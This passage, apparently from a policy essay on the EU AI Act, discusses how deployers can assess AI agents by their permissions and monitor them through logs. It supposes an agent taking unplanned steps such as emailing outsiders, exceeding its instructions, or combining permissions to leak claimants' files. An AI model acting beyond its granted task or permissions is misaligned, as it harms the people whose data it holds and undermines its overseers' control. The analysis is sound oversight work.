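The second stage assumes that the deployer can describe its use. This is harder when the system is an agent that decides its own steps. Suppose the office tells an agent to clear the backlog of letters. The agent might sort them, write replies, look up claimants' records or email a landlord to check an address. The office knows the goal it set but may not have thought of every step, such as the email, and the steps it missed are new uses that nobody assessed.

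The Act's rules fit AI agents poorly. Deployers have a duty to ensure that the data they put into a high-risk system are representative enough for its intended purpose, a requirement that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls "ostensibly static". An agent that searches for its own information isn't working from data the deployer chose, though the rule leaves some room for a more flexible reading.

A deployer can assess permissions instead of uses. It lists the records the agent can read, the messages it can send and the payments it can make, and considers the worst use of each. The office would probably see at once that an agent sorting letters doesn't need to send email. Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, as when an agent that can read claimants' files can also write to outsiders and so leak the files. Ten permissions make 45 pairs, which a careful clerk could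 check in an afternoon.

The provider would also need to report how often the agent goes beyond its instructions with a given set of permissions, which the provider can test before release without knowing the customer. The office would still have to keep a log of what the agent does and have someone read it, because a long task can combine permissions in ways that a list of pairs doesn't show.
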